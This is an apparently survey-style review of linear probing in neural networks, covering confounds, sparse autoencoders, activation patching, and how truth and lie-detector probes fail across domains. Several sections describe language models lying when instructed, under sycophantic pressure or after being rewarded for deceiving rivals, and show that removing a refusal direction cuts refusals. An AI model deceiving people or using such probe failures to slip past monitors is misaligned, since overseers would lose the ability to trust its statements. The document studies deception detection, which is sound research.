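Having some mismatched examples is not always enough either. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, 2022) proved that a probe may use a confound even when the concept alone would give 100% accuracy. Their proof covers probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. Unpenalised logistic regression converges to such a boundary on separable data. These probes use the confound if it separates positives from negatives among the examples nearest to the boundary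 of a probe that uses only the concept.

A small change to the example meets this condition. Suppose the concept is five times as strong in the mismatched cases, as might happen if writers mark gender more heavily where readers would not expect it. The positives now lie at (1, 2) and (5, −2), and the negatives at (−1, −2) and (−5, 2). The clean probe (1, 0) and the probe (1, 1) both classify every example correctly, but the clean probe has a margin of 1 and the other has a margin of 3/√2, or about 2.1, so maximising the margin selects (1, 1). In a new domain, this probe gives a mismatched positive of ordinary strength, at (1, −2), a score of −1 and so misclassifies it. Perfect accuracy on training data that include mismatched cases therefore does not rule out a confound.

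### Labels that depend on the text collection

Researchers can also start with a direction and infer its meaning from the inputs that score highest on it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can be badly misleading. They ran BERT, an early language model from Google, on about 625,000 sentences from four collections. They then took a sample of neurons, each one coordinate of the 768-dimensional final activation, and looked at the ten sentences that most activated each neuron.

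On Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most described historical events and began with dates. In novels, the top sentences showed characters pulling out documents or walkie-talkies. The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

Randomly chosen directions looked as meaningful as neurons. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% for ten sentences picked at random. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of the activation space. Each collection occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences at the extreme end of any direction therefore tend to come from a cluster of related sentences, and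 the cluster differs for each collection.

They did find directions with some consistent meaning. For 915 common words and word fragments, they checked whether each one's frequency rose or fell steadily along each neuron. It did for 23% to 30% of the neuron–word pairs within a single collection. Only about 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four collections, though this is still far more than chance would produce. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, adds that testing a label on other collections can refute the label but cannot show that the model uses the direction.

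The directions a sparse autoencoder finds already depend on the text used to train it. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, using the same settings and 400 million word fragments each. One was trained on web text and the other on conversations with chatbots. They then computed a refusal direction as the difference between the model's mean activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions, and tried to rebuild it from each autoencoder's learned directions.

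A single entry from the chat dictionary approximated the refusal direction better than 32 entries from the web dictionary. The chat entry responded at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, and removing its direction from the model's activations reduced refusals more than removing that of the best web entry. The web entry responded to words such as "bomb" wherever they appeared. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for the web dictionary to have a separate entry for them. The gap would have been hard to predict from standard quality scores, because the two autoencoders accounted for 81% and 75% of the variation in the activations on chat data.

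The training text mattered more than the version of the model. An autoencoder trained on the base model (the version before chat training) with chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text. These results come from one small model, with one autoencoder per condition, but later work is consistent with them. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues that a dictionary of fixed size, trained on broad data, fills up with common patterns. Its autoencoders trained on medical text found more specific medical features than general-purpose ones did.

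The refusal direction was already present in the chat model, and a simple difference of means was enough to find it. So when a dictionary has no suitable entry for a concept in a new domain, the network may still represent that concept. Fitting a direction with labelled examples is a quick way to check, and it often works better than using the dictionary. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at detecting concepts in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, and Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* that ordinary probes beat autoencoder features within a domain at recognising answerable questions.

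### Directions fitted for their effect

One response to confounds is to choose a direction by what it does to the model's output. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on input A, stores an activation, and inserts it while the model processes input B. The subspace version replaces only the part of B's activation that lies along a direction v of length 1:

x_B + (v·x_A − v·x_B) v.

Distributed alignment search trains v until this swap changes the output as a change in the concept would. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the method can succeed by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use.

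Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input. An input x gives the hidden activation (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x. Only the third unit passes the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no influence on the output, and the second could influence the output but is always 0. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, a mixture of the first two units, changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for input 5 even though the third unit is unchanged, because the two inputs differ in the first unit and patching along the mixed direction adds part of that difference to the second.

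Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They gave it unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John hands something to someone, and the model correctly supplied "Mary" as the next word. They trained a direction in the hidden units of one feedforward block to represent the order of the names. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, by 47%. When they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 14%. Replacing all of the block's hidden activations should have reduced the preference at least as much, but it slightly strengthened it. They even found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

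In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They applied the removal test to the third unit in the toy network, which clearly carries the signal, and found that the unit lost 80% of its effect. They also pointed out that the GPT-2 patch changed the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this task, so halving the preference by patching just one is substantial.

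The reply shows that a good direction can fail the removal test, but it does less to explain why replacing the whole block had no such effect. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the model's running activation. That direction cut the preference by 141%, enough to reverse it on average, and by 128% after a similar removal. Replacing the whole activation there cut the preference by 124%, a broadly similar effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that even this direction has a larger effect than replacing the whole activation.

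Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond one method. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce activations unlike any the network produces naturally. Some are harmless, but others can activate hidden pathways. Checking that an edit is no larger than natural variation will not catch every case. *Whose Effect Is It?* found trained directions that passed this check but still had effects the unmodified models do not produce. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) added known pathways, inactive on ordinary prompts, to real models in order to compare ways of detecting such effects.

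A direction of this kind is unlikely to transfer well. In the toy network, the size of the patch's effect comes from the first unit, which the output ignores. In a larger network, training does little to keep such a unit correlated with the concept on unfamiliar inputs, because errors in the unit don't raise the loss.

### Checks before an out-of-domain test

Crossed data contain every combination of the concept and a suspected confound, ideally in equal numbers. In the (c, 2s) example, the difference of means would score 100% on the matched cases in a crossed test set and 0% on the mismatched ones. Its overall accuracy of 90% hid this failure. Fitting on crossed data would have prevented it, because s would average 0 in both groups and the difference of means would be (2, 0). However, researchers can only cross confounds they have thought of.

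Control labels test whether a probe's score reflects the concept. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang gave each word a fixed random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe with low selectivity may score well by memorising labels rather than by detecting the concept.

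A control can target a specific confound by shuffling the real labels only among examples with the same level of that confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predict whether a model will reach the right answer. A probe could have scored well by detecting only how far through the text an activation came from, so the control shuffled labels among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with average gains in AUROC of 0.28 and 0.26 on the two models. In the (c, 2s) example, shuffling c among cases with the same s produces control labels that s alone predicts with 90% accuracy. The difference of means also scores 90% on the real labels, so its selectivity is zero.

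*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task with fixed random labels rewards pure memorisation, which makes it unlike a natural task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially on a network with random weights, so it depends on the activations as well as the probe. Reporting both the task score and the control score is therefore better than reporting only the difference between them.

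The remaining baseline is an untrained network with the same design but random weights. A probe may do well on this network because random layers can preserve a lot of information about the input, so a high score on the trained network doesn't necessarily reflect anything that network learned. Hewitt and Liang found that one layer of the language model ELMo did about as well as a random baseline at identifying parts of speech, but with much higher selectivity. A similar check is worthwhile for sparse autoencoders, because *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that versions with components frozen at random values nearly matched trained ones on several scores.

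A classifier that uses only surface features of the text can be a stricter baseline than chance. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies whose instructions a model follows when they conflict, trained one on facts about the prompts. Its best activation probe scored 0.97, 17 points above that classifier and much further above chance. Anyone testing a probe in a new domain has to run these baselines again there. If surface features predict the concept less well in that domain, the probe's score may fall either because the probe relied on them or because the new examples are harder for any method.

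## Testing a direction on new subject matter: the case of truth

Researchers have tested transfer more thoroughly for truth than for any other concept. A direction that separated true statements from false ones would help people check a model's claims where they don't know the answers, but only if it worked on subjects for which nobody had labelled examples.

Studies of "truth" use three labels. Some probes classify statements in the input, such as "The city of Paris is in France", as true or false. Others predict whether the model's own answer to a question is correct. Lie detectors predict whether the model's statement conflicts with what the model represents as true. A model that repeats a common misconception it has learned gives a false answer without lying, so a good probe for one label may be a poor one for another.

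### Reading a transfer table

A transfer test needs a labelled dataset for each domain. The researcher sets aside part of each dataset, fits a probe on the rest, and runs every probe on every held-out part without refitting. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, did this for three kinds of deception. In one dataset, the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) told the model to give false answers. In another, the model played a character who deceives people, and in the last its answer contradicted an estimate of its own belief. These are the AUROCs for the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3:

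| Probe fitted on | Tested on instructed falsehoods | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed falsehoods | 0.998 | 0.512 | 0.215 |
| Role-play | 0.874 | 0.982 | 0.854 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.327 | 0.488 | 1.000 |

The diagonal gives each probe's score in its own domain. All three scores are nearly perfect, so local linearity holds. Some test sets are harder than others, so the loss from transfer is the gap between an off-diagonal score and the diagonal score in the same column. Transfer can be asymmetric: the role-play probe works fairly well on instructed falsehoods, but the instructed-falsehood probe performs close to chance on role-play. This may be because the role-play data vary more and so rule out more confounds.

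The probe in the top row scored 0.215, far below 0.5, so its direction is still related to deception in the new domain, but with the opposite sign. Reversing the probe's sign would raise the score to 0.785. The probe that scored 0.488 is useless with either sign, because reversing it would only raise the score to 0.512.

Each probe in the table uses the layer that worked best in its own domain, which might have been the wrong layer for the other domains. Kumar checked this on the two larger models by refitting the probes at the target domain's best layer. Average transfer got slightly worse.

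Kumar concludes that deception has no single direction, partly because a probe restricted to the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most, scored only 0.61 to 0.80 on instructed falsehoods. But the unrestricted probe also uses a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998. The failures in the table show that the probes did not transfer, but they don't settle whether global linearity holds.

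### Statements with "not"

The best-known case for a truth direction is *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). They used fixed templates to write simple statements about topics such as cities, the meanings of Spanish words, and which of two numbers is larger. They recorded activations from LLaMA-2 models at the full stop ending each statement. In the two larger models, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups along the directions of greatest variation. Probes fitted on one dataset also worked on others with different topics and sentence structures.

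In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for why a network that only predicts text would develop a truth direction. They suggest that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so distinguishing the two helps a model predict what comes next. They trained a one-layer network on artificial data with this property. The network first memorised individual facts and later began to separate true from false linearly.

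Levinstein and Herrmann had already objected that truth probes failed on trivial changes to statements. When they tested Azaria and Mitchell's earlier probes on statements with "not" added, accuracy fell by roughly 20%, according to the review of earlier work in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025).

Marks and Tegmark found signs of the same problem in their own plots. In one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the one for the negated statements. They suggest a confound they call close association. A close association between a city and a country correlates with truth in statements like "Beijing is in China" but with falsehood in negations like "Beijing is not in China". The correlation between the text's probability and its truth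 also changed sign, from 0.85 for statements about cities to −0.63 for their negations. Training on both sets together breaks the link between association and truth.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) later found that this failure depends heavily on the layer. The study fitted probes at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

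Poulis and colleagues explain the change with two directions from earlier work by Bürger and colleagues. The general direction separates true from false statements regardless of wording, while the reversing direction flips when a statement is negated. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. The two shares were equal at layer 12, and the general direction dominated in later layers. A researcher who chose the earliest layer with near-perfect in-domain accuracy would therefore have picked one of the worst layers for transfer.

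### Typos, word order and translation

A probe can also fail on reworded statements because the model's representations no longer separate the true ones from the false ones. To test for this, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, reworded statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, rearranging them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, translating them into French and Spanish, or negating them. They fitted a new probe for each kind of rewording, so their results show whether a linear probe can separate true from false within that kind, not whether an existing probe transfers to it.

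On simple statements in their original wording, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96. The scores declined as the altered text became more surprising to the model, which Haller and colleagues measured by perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier text) ),

where u₁ to u_N are the word fragments of the statement. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely fragments. Translation was an exception, because it lowered the AUROC substantially without raising perplexity.

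Negation did not worsen the performance of a newly fitted non-linear probe, the type Azaria and Mitchell had used. This suggests that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found lay in the fitted probe, and that the activations still separated true statements from false ones. The effect of typos is harder to interpret. Scores fell about as steeply on questions the model had answered correctly, but it had answered them in their original wording and may not have recognised the facts once there were enough typos. Scores on familiar topics were not reliably more robust either, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Merullo and colleagues' finding that frequent facts have better linear representations.

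### Perfect transfer from a shared template

A high transfer score can be as misleading as a low one. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) collected honest and false answers from a small Qwen model about 12 facts in each of geography, science and history. A probe fitted on any one subject had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two. However, every false answer followed a prompt that set up a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. As Nyoma acknowledges, a probe that detected only the game prompt, and not lying, would get a perfect score on all three subjects.

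Nyoma then added lies told in a bluffing game, where the model had to make the user believe something false. Probes fitted on one game and tested on the other, within the same family of models, had an average AUROC of 0.873. That is well above chance, but we can't attribute the whole drop from 1.000 to the template, because these probes also used a different input, the similarity of each activation to the activations for 48 reference prompts.

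Kumar's data contain more direct evidence of this confound. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had been told to lie but answered correctly. The probe separated these correct answers from honest answers as well as it separated real falsehoods, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 for the 4-billion-parameter model. It was therefore detecting the instruction to deceive, or the model's response to that instruction, rather than whether the answer was false.

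To rule this out, a researcher can put true and false answers after the same prompt. Changing the subject from geography to history does not break the link between the prompt and the label.

### Seven question-answering tasks

Azizian and colleagues used more varied material. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model questions from seven existing datasets, which covered general knowledge, search questions, trivia, questions about a passage, biology and arithmetic.

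TriviaQA, which pairs trivia questions with passages, belongs to both of the first two groups. Each probe had to predict whether an answer was correct from the activation at the end of that answer.

Probes transferred well among the general-knowledge datasets and poorly between most other pairs. The cosine similarity between probes was usually below 0.5, though it exceeded 0.7 for two of the general-knowledge sets. Azizian and colleagues also fitted sparse probes, which set most weights to zero. For most pairs of tasks, the sparse probes shared less than 15% of the coordinates they used. The researchers concluded that models have several geometries of truth, which are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent".

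The researchers tried several ways to improve transfer. Probes fitted on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe fitted on that task, and no weighted sum of the other six probes matched it. Non-linear probes did no better. They also raised the threshold for accepting an answer as correct, aiming to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. The strictest method accepted 9% of wrong answers on average, but it also rejected about three quarters of the correct ones.

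These experiments are good evidence against transfer but weaker evidence against a common direction. A single probe fitted on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the seven task-specific probes, and so did a probe made by adding their weights. Azizian and colleagues take the success of the summed probe as a sign that the directions are orthogonal and don't interfere. That may be right, but the result also means that one direction works reasonably well for all seven tasks, as (1, 1) did in the two-dimensional example.

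"Orthogonal" is also a strong word for similarities of up to 0.5, since two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, set out to reconcile these results. They propose that a model has many truth directions at once, some of which work in nearly every domain, some in a few and some in only one. Their main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and five kinds of statement:

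- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, where the model judges whether a described action is wrong

There were about 1,200 examples of each of the first four kinds and 4,000 of the last. Except in the ethical set, true and false statements followed the same request, "Please tell me a fact", so a probe could not separate them by recognising the prompt.

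They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they recorded the model's answer to a science or mathematics question. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. Each lie had a control with the same question and biography, in which the expert preferred the model's original answer.

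In the other dataset, which they call expectation-inverted, the user told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. They labelled false statements honest, because the user had asked for them, and true statements lies.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 in its own domain. Probes fitted on any one of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four, for example at 0.99 from definitional to empirical statements. They also transferred to some existing tests of deception, but scored only about 0.55 on both new datasets of lies. The expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Because its labels are the reverse of literal truth, this score means it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

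A single probe trained on the pooled data then did well in every domain, about as well as the best individual probes. This is good evidence for global linearity over the domains tested. Probes had transferred poorly from one domain to another because they were fitted on too narrow a set of examples.

It is less clear that the common direction represents truth. The pooled probe has to score false statements higher in the expectation-inverted data and true statements higher in the other sets. A linear readout of literal truth and prompt type can't do this, just as it can't fit the XOR pattern. The activations must contain something else that is useful in both cases, and one candidate is whether the statement is what the prompt asked for. That would be a true statement after "Please tell me a fact" and a false one after an instruction to be dishonest.

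A probe that works on the pooled training domains may still fail on a new one. Azizian and colleagues' probes failed on the task left out of training, but Kumar had more success with changes of style. Probes fitted on plain answers fell to chance on the largest Gemma 3 model when the answers were in styles such as pirate talk or slang. After Kumar added four styles to the training data, the average AUROC on four other styles was 0.983. Pooling may therefore help more when the new domain differs from the training domains in the same way that they differ from one another.

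### A better measure of similarity

If two probes can be nearly orthogonal and still agree, cosine similarity is a poor way to compare them. Ying and colleagues used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity instead:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / ( √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B) ).

Here w_A and w_B are the probes fitted on domains A and B, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations from B, computed over both classes together. Replacing Σ with the identity matrix gives the ordinary cosine.

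The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on B. The numerator is the covariance between the scores, and each square root is the standard deviation of one probe's scores. If A's probe gives nearly the same scores as a probe that works well on B, it must also rank the examples in B well.

For example, suppose the activations in B have two independent coordinates, with variances of 4 and 0.01, and the probes' weights are w_A = (1, 5) and w_B = (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 25)/26, or about −0.92, so they look nearly opposite. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (4 − 0.25)/(4 + 0.25), or about 0.88. The weights differ only on the second coordinate, which hardly varies, so the probes' scores are almost the same. Real activations have many such coordinates. In Ying and colleagues' data, nearly all the variation lay in fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions.

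The Mahalanobis cosine predicted AUROC in the new domain with an R² of 0.98, where 1 means that all the points lie on a straight line. The ordinary cosine was a weaker predictor, with an R² of 0.56, and was close to zero for most pairs of domains, including some with excellent transfer.

A follow-up, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explains why the relationship is so nearly straight. Let s be the distance between the average scores of the two classes in B, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve and the classes are the same size, then

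AUROC = Φ( s/√2 ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When B's own probe separates its classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is approximately s/√(4 + s²). Both quantities rise with s and level off in a similar way, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. At s = 1 the AUROC is 0.76 and the cosine 0.45, and at s = 2 they are 0.92 and 0.71.

The relationship also held for six datasets on gender classification, with an R² of 0.976, compared with 0.723 for the ordinary cosine. It was weaker for probes fitted by difference of means (0.79) and, in simulations, when the classes differed greatly in size. The main practical limitation is that computing w_B requires labelled examples from the new domain, which could be used to measure the AUROC directly. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it.

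Low ordinary cosines therefore don't show that two tasks lack a common truth signal, which removes one of Azizian and colleagues' arguments. But this doesn't explain the transfer failures they measured. Those failures may be worse than the ones Ying and colleagues found partly because Azizian and colleagues' tasks are less alike. For example, predicting whether a small model has solved a word problem is a different task from recognising that a triangle has three sides.

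### Removing directions

To look for the range of directions they had proposed, Ying and colleagues erased some and tested what remained. They fitted a probe on all domains, scaled its direction v to length 1, and removed that direction from every activation:

x′ = x − (v·x) v.

They then fitted another probe on the result and repeated the process. The first five directions were orthogonal to one another and all had high accuracy across the domains, so orthogonal directions can carry the same signal. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test about insider trading.

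After removing about 20 directions that worked in all or several domains, they fitted probes on each domain separately. Most of these probes still did well in their own domain but were near chance in the others. In another experiment, they erased everything that linearly predicted one kind of truth and refitted the probes. Probes for the other kinds remained nearly perfect in their own domains and still transferred to some others, but failed completely on the rest. Erasing a different kind of truth made different transfers fail, as we would expect if the domains share different, overlapping sets of directions.

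The results show that directions of varying generality exist in the activations, but not that an ordinary probe would find them or that the model treats each as a separate kind of truth. A domain-specific direction might also reflect a pattern in how the dataset's false statements were written, since a language model wrote most of them.

Further training can change how truth directions are arranged in a model. Ying and colleagues compared Llama models before and after chat training. Probes fitted on four kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in both the original 70B and 8B models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in their chat versions. The Qwen models showed the same pattern only when the probes were fitted with a stronger penalty on large weights. A direction validated on one version of a model therefore needs a new test after further training.

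### Steering with general and specific directions

Domain-specific directions worked better for steering than general ones. Ying and colleagues added directions to activations in Llama 3.1 8B as it processed 1,024 factual questions, each with a right answer and a wrong answer of the same type. On average, domain-specific directions raised the log-odds of the right answer over the wrong one by 0.05 (about a 5% increase in the odds), while general directions lowered them by 0.07 (about a 7% decrease).

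The effects were small and changed the model's confidence more than its answers. The test also favoured directions from factual datasets because all the questions were factual. The sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm than the general one. A safer conclusion is that a direction from a matching domain steers better, and that a direction may steer poorly even if it is good for detection.

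### Harder statements and explicit instructions

Most truth datasets contain facts a model can simply recall. Poulis and colleagues made the statements harder while keeping the subject the same. Probes for single facts about cities transferred well to negations and to pairs of facts joined by "and". The same probes did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names.

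Fitting on a more similar task didn't solve the problem. A probe fitted on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, but a probe fitted on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the longer lists had a usable direction that the first probe didn't capture. Scores fell similarly in arithmetic from one operation to two and three. With one prompt, even a probe fitted on three-operation sums scored only 0.59 on new ones, so there was little for any linear probe to transfer. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could do these sums. If it couldn't, it may have had no correct judgement to represent.

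They also compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, probes fitted on the two versions were almost orthogonal in many layers. Ordinary cosine similarity exaggerates such differences, but transfer from bare statements to questions also dropped sharply at some layers. The question did improve transfer between subjects. Probes fitted on two-operation sums transferred only weakly to simple facts when the statements stood alone, but averaged 0.96 when the model was instructed to judge them. Asking for a judgement may lead the model to represent correctness more uniformly.

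### What lie detectors pick up

The same confounds affect probes built to catch lies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the answer the model gives as an ordinary assistant, even when the answer suited the character.

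In the first test, true answers came after an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones came after a character prompt, so the prompt alone was enough to identify the label. In the second, both came after the character prompt. In a further test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction, such as one to use square brackets, and the wrong answer complied with it. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the existing probes and a new one.

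| What the probe was fitted on | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, with negations, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
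| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The four older probes look about equally good in the first column. When the prompt is the same for both kinds of answer, two of them fall below chance. All four are strongly biased toward the wrong answer when it is the one that follows instructions.

The new probe is ordinary logistic regression, fitted partly on simple true and false statements. In a third of its training examples, the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer to a yes/no question, but the label still follows the facts, so truth and compliance are opposed. The probe's perfect score on the compliance test is therefore unsurprising. Its success on the characters is more informative, because the training data contained no characters.

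Von Klinski and colleagues also label statements differently from Ying and colleagues. If a model told to be dishonest makes a true statement, von Klinski and colleagues label it truthful, while Ying and colleagues' expectation-inverted set labels it a lie. The two teams could therefore fit opposite directions to the same activations. A researcher has to decide which labeling scheme a truth direction is meant to represent before asking whether it transfers.

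Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, reproduced this ambiguity in a simple game. A prompt gives the model a secret 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true value and the required answer are always the same with allies, so a probe fitted only on those conversations could be detecting either. When the probe is tested on conversations with rivals, the two labels are always opposite, so its AUROCs for them must add up to 1.

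In a Gemma model that had been rewarded in training for lying to rivals, the probe fitted on conversations with allies scored 0.006 for the true value in conversations with rivals. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. This second probe had about twice as many training examples and may have been detecting a copy of the number in the prompt, but the information was still present in linear form. The first probe's low score therefore doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

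High in-domain accuracy did not show whether a probe would work out of domain. For one version of the prompt, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both perfect on new conversations with allies. When the same conversations were with rivals instead, one probe scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

One of two broad responses to these failures is to look for a part of the activation that carries over to the new domain. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) finds that probes using only a few principal components of the original domain can transfer almost as well as probes fitted on the new one. Choosing the components is difficult, because how well each one separates the classes, in either domain, doesn't identify the right set. A language model that judged the components by the examples that activated them most strongly recovered part of that set without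 seeing any data from the new domain.

The other response is to use a separate probe for each kind of deception instead of a universal detector. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved AUROC by 0.032 with a single probe for all kinds and by 0.108 with a probe matched to each kind. They chose the matches after seeing the results, so the larger gain is an upper limit. Matching also requires whoever deploys the probe to know what kind of deception to expect.

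Testing a probe against known confounds helps, but it can't rule out confounds nobody has thought of. On the newer Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' confound tests, including the one for compliance. But it scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

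## Testing a direction across unlike images

Images can have labels that nobody disputes, such as the number of dots shown, whereas people can disagree about whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying. Images also allow a harder test of transfer, because a handwritten 3 and three raised fingers have almost nothing in common as patterns of pixels. Sonthalia and colleagues ran this kind of test on 46 image encoders, networks that turn an image into an activation. Some had learned to sort photographs into fixed categories (supervised training). CLIP and SigLIP models had learned to match images with their captions, and most of the others had learned mainly from images alone.

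The study covered ten concept changes. The change from 2 to 3 used four domains: handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and computer-drawn spheres. Young to old used faces and hands, and dog to horse used photographs, sketches and other styles. The other seven were changes in attributes, such as dry to wet or clean to dirty, each in four to ten domains such as kitchens and carpets.

### Approximate pairs and direction consistency

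A writer can change "king" to "queen" and leave the rest of a sentence alone, but a photograph of a clean kitchen has no exact counterpart that differs only in being dirty. Sonthalia and colleagues therefore built approximate counterfactual pairs. Within each domain, they took equal numbers of images with each value of the concept and matched them one to one to minimize the total distance between paired activations. They assumed that images with nearby activations are similar in other respects.

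Each pair k gives a displacement Δₖ, the arrow from the first activation to the second. The direction consistency score measures how well the displacements agree:

DC = (1/n) Σₖ cos( Δₖ, v₋ₖ ),

where n is the number of pairs and v₋ₖ is the average of all the displacements except Δₖ. Leaving out Δₖ prevents a pair from agreeing with itself. A score of 1 means that all the displacements are parallel. To compare domains, the researchers averaged all the displacements in domain A and took the mean cosine between that direction and each displacement in domain B.

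The baseline used displacements between random images from all the domains for that concept in place of the displacements being scored. A score counted as detectable if it was significantly higher than this baseline, with a stricter threshold for concepts with more domains. The table gives the share of tests passed across all 46 models.

| Change | Within a domain | Between domains |
|---|---|---|
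| Dog to horse | 100% | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 100% | 94.6% |
| Foggy to sunny | 99.6% | 85.5% |
| Ancient to modern | 100% | 81.7% |
| Bright to dark | 99.5% | 77.2% |
| Ripe to unripe | 100% | 68.5% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| 2 to 3 | 100% | 46.9% |
| Cooked to raw | 97.8% | 44.7% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |

Sonthalia and colleagues call this pattern fragmented linearity, meaning that a concept has a consistent direction within each domain, but that direction doesn't transfer to other domains. They suggest that dog to horse and young to old do best because their visual cues stay similar across domains. A horse has much the same shape in a sketch as in a photograph, and wrinkles appear on both faces and hands.

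### What counts as detectable

Random pairs point in all directions, so their average cosine is close to zero and even a very small score can exceed it. In a large supervised model, 4 of the 12 comparisons between domains passed for the 2-to-3 direction, with scores of only 0.03 to 0.05. The 46.9% therefore includes directions nearly at right angles to each other.

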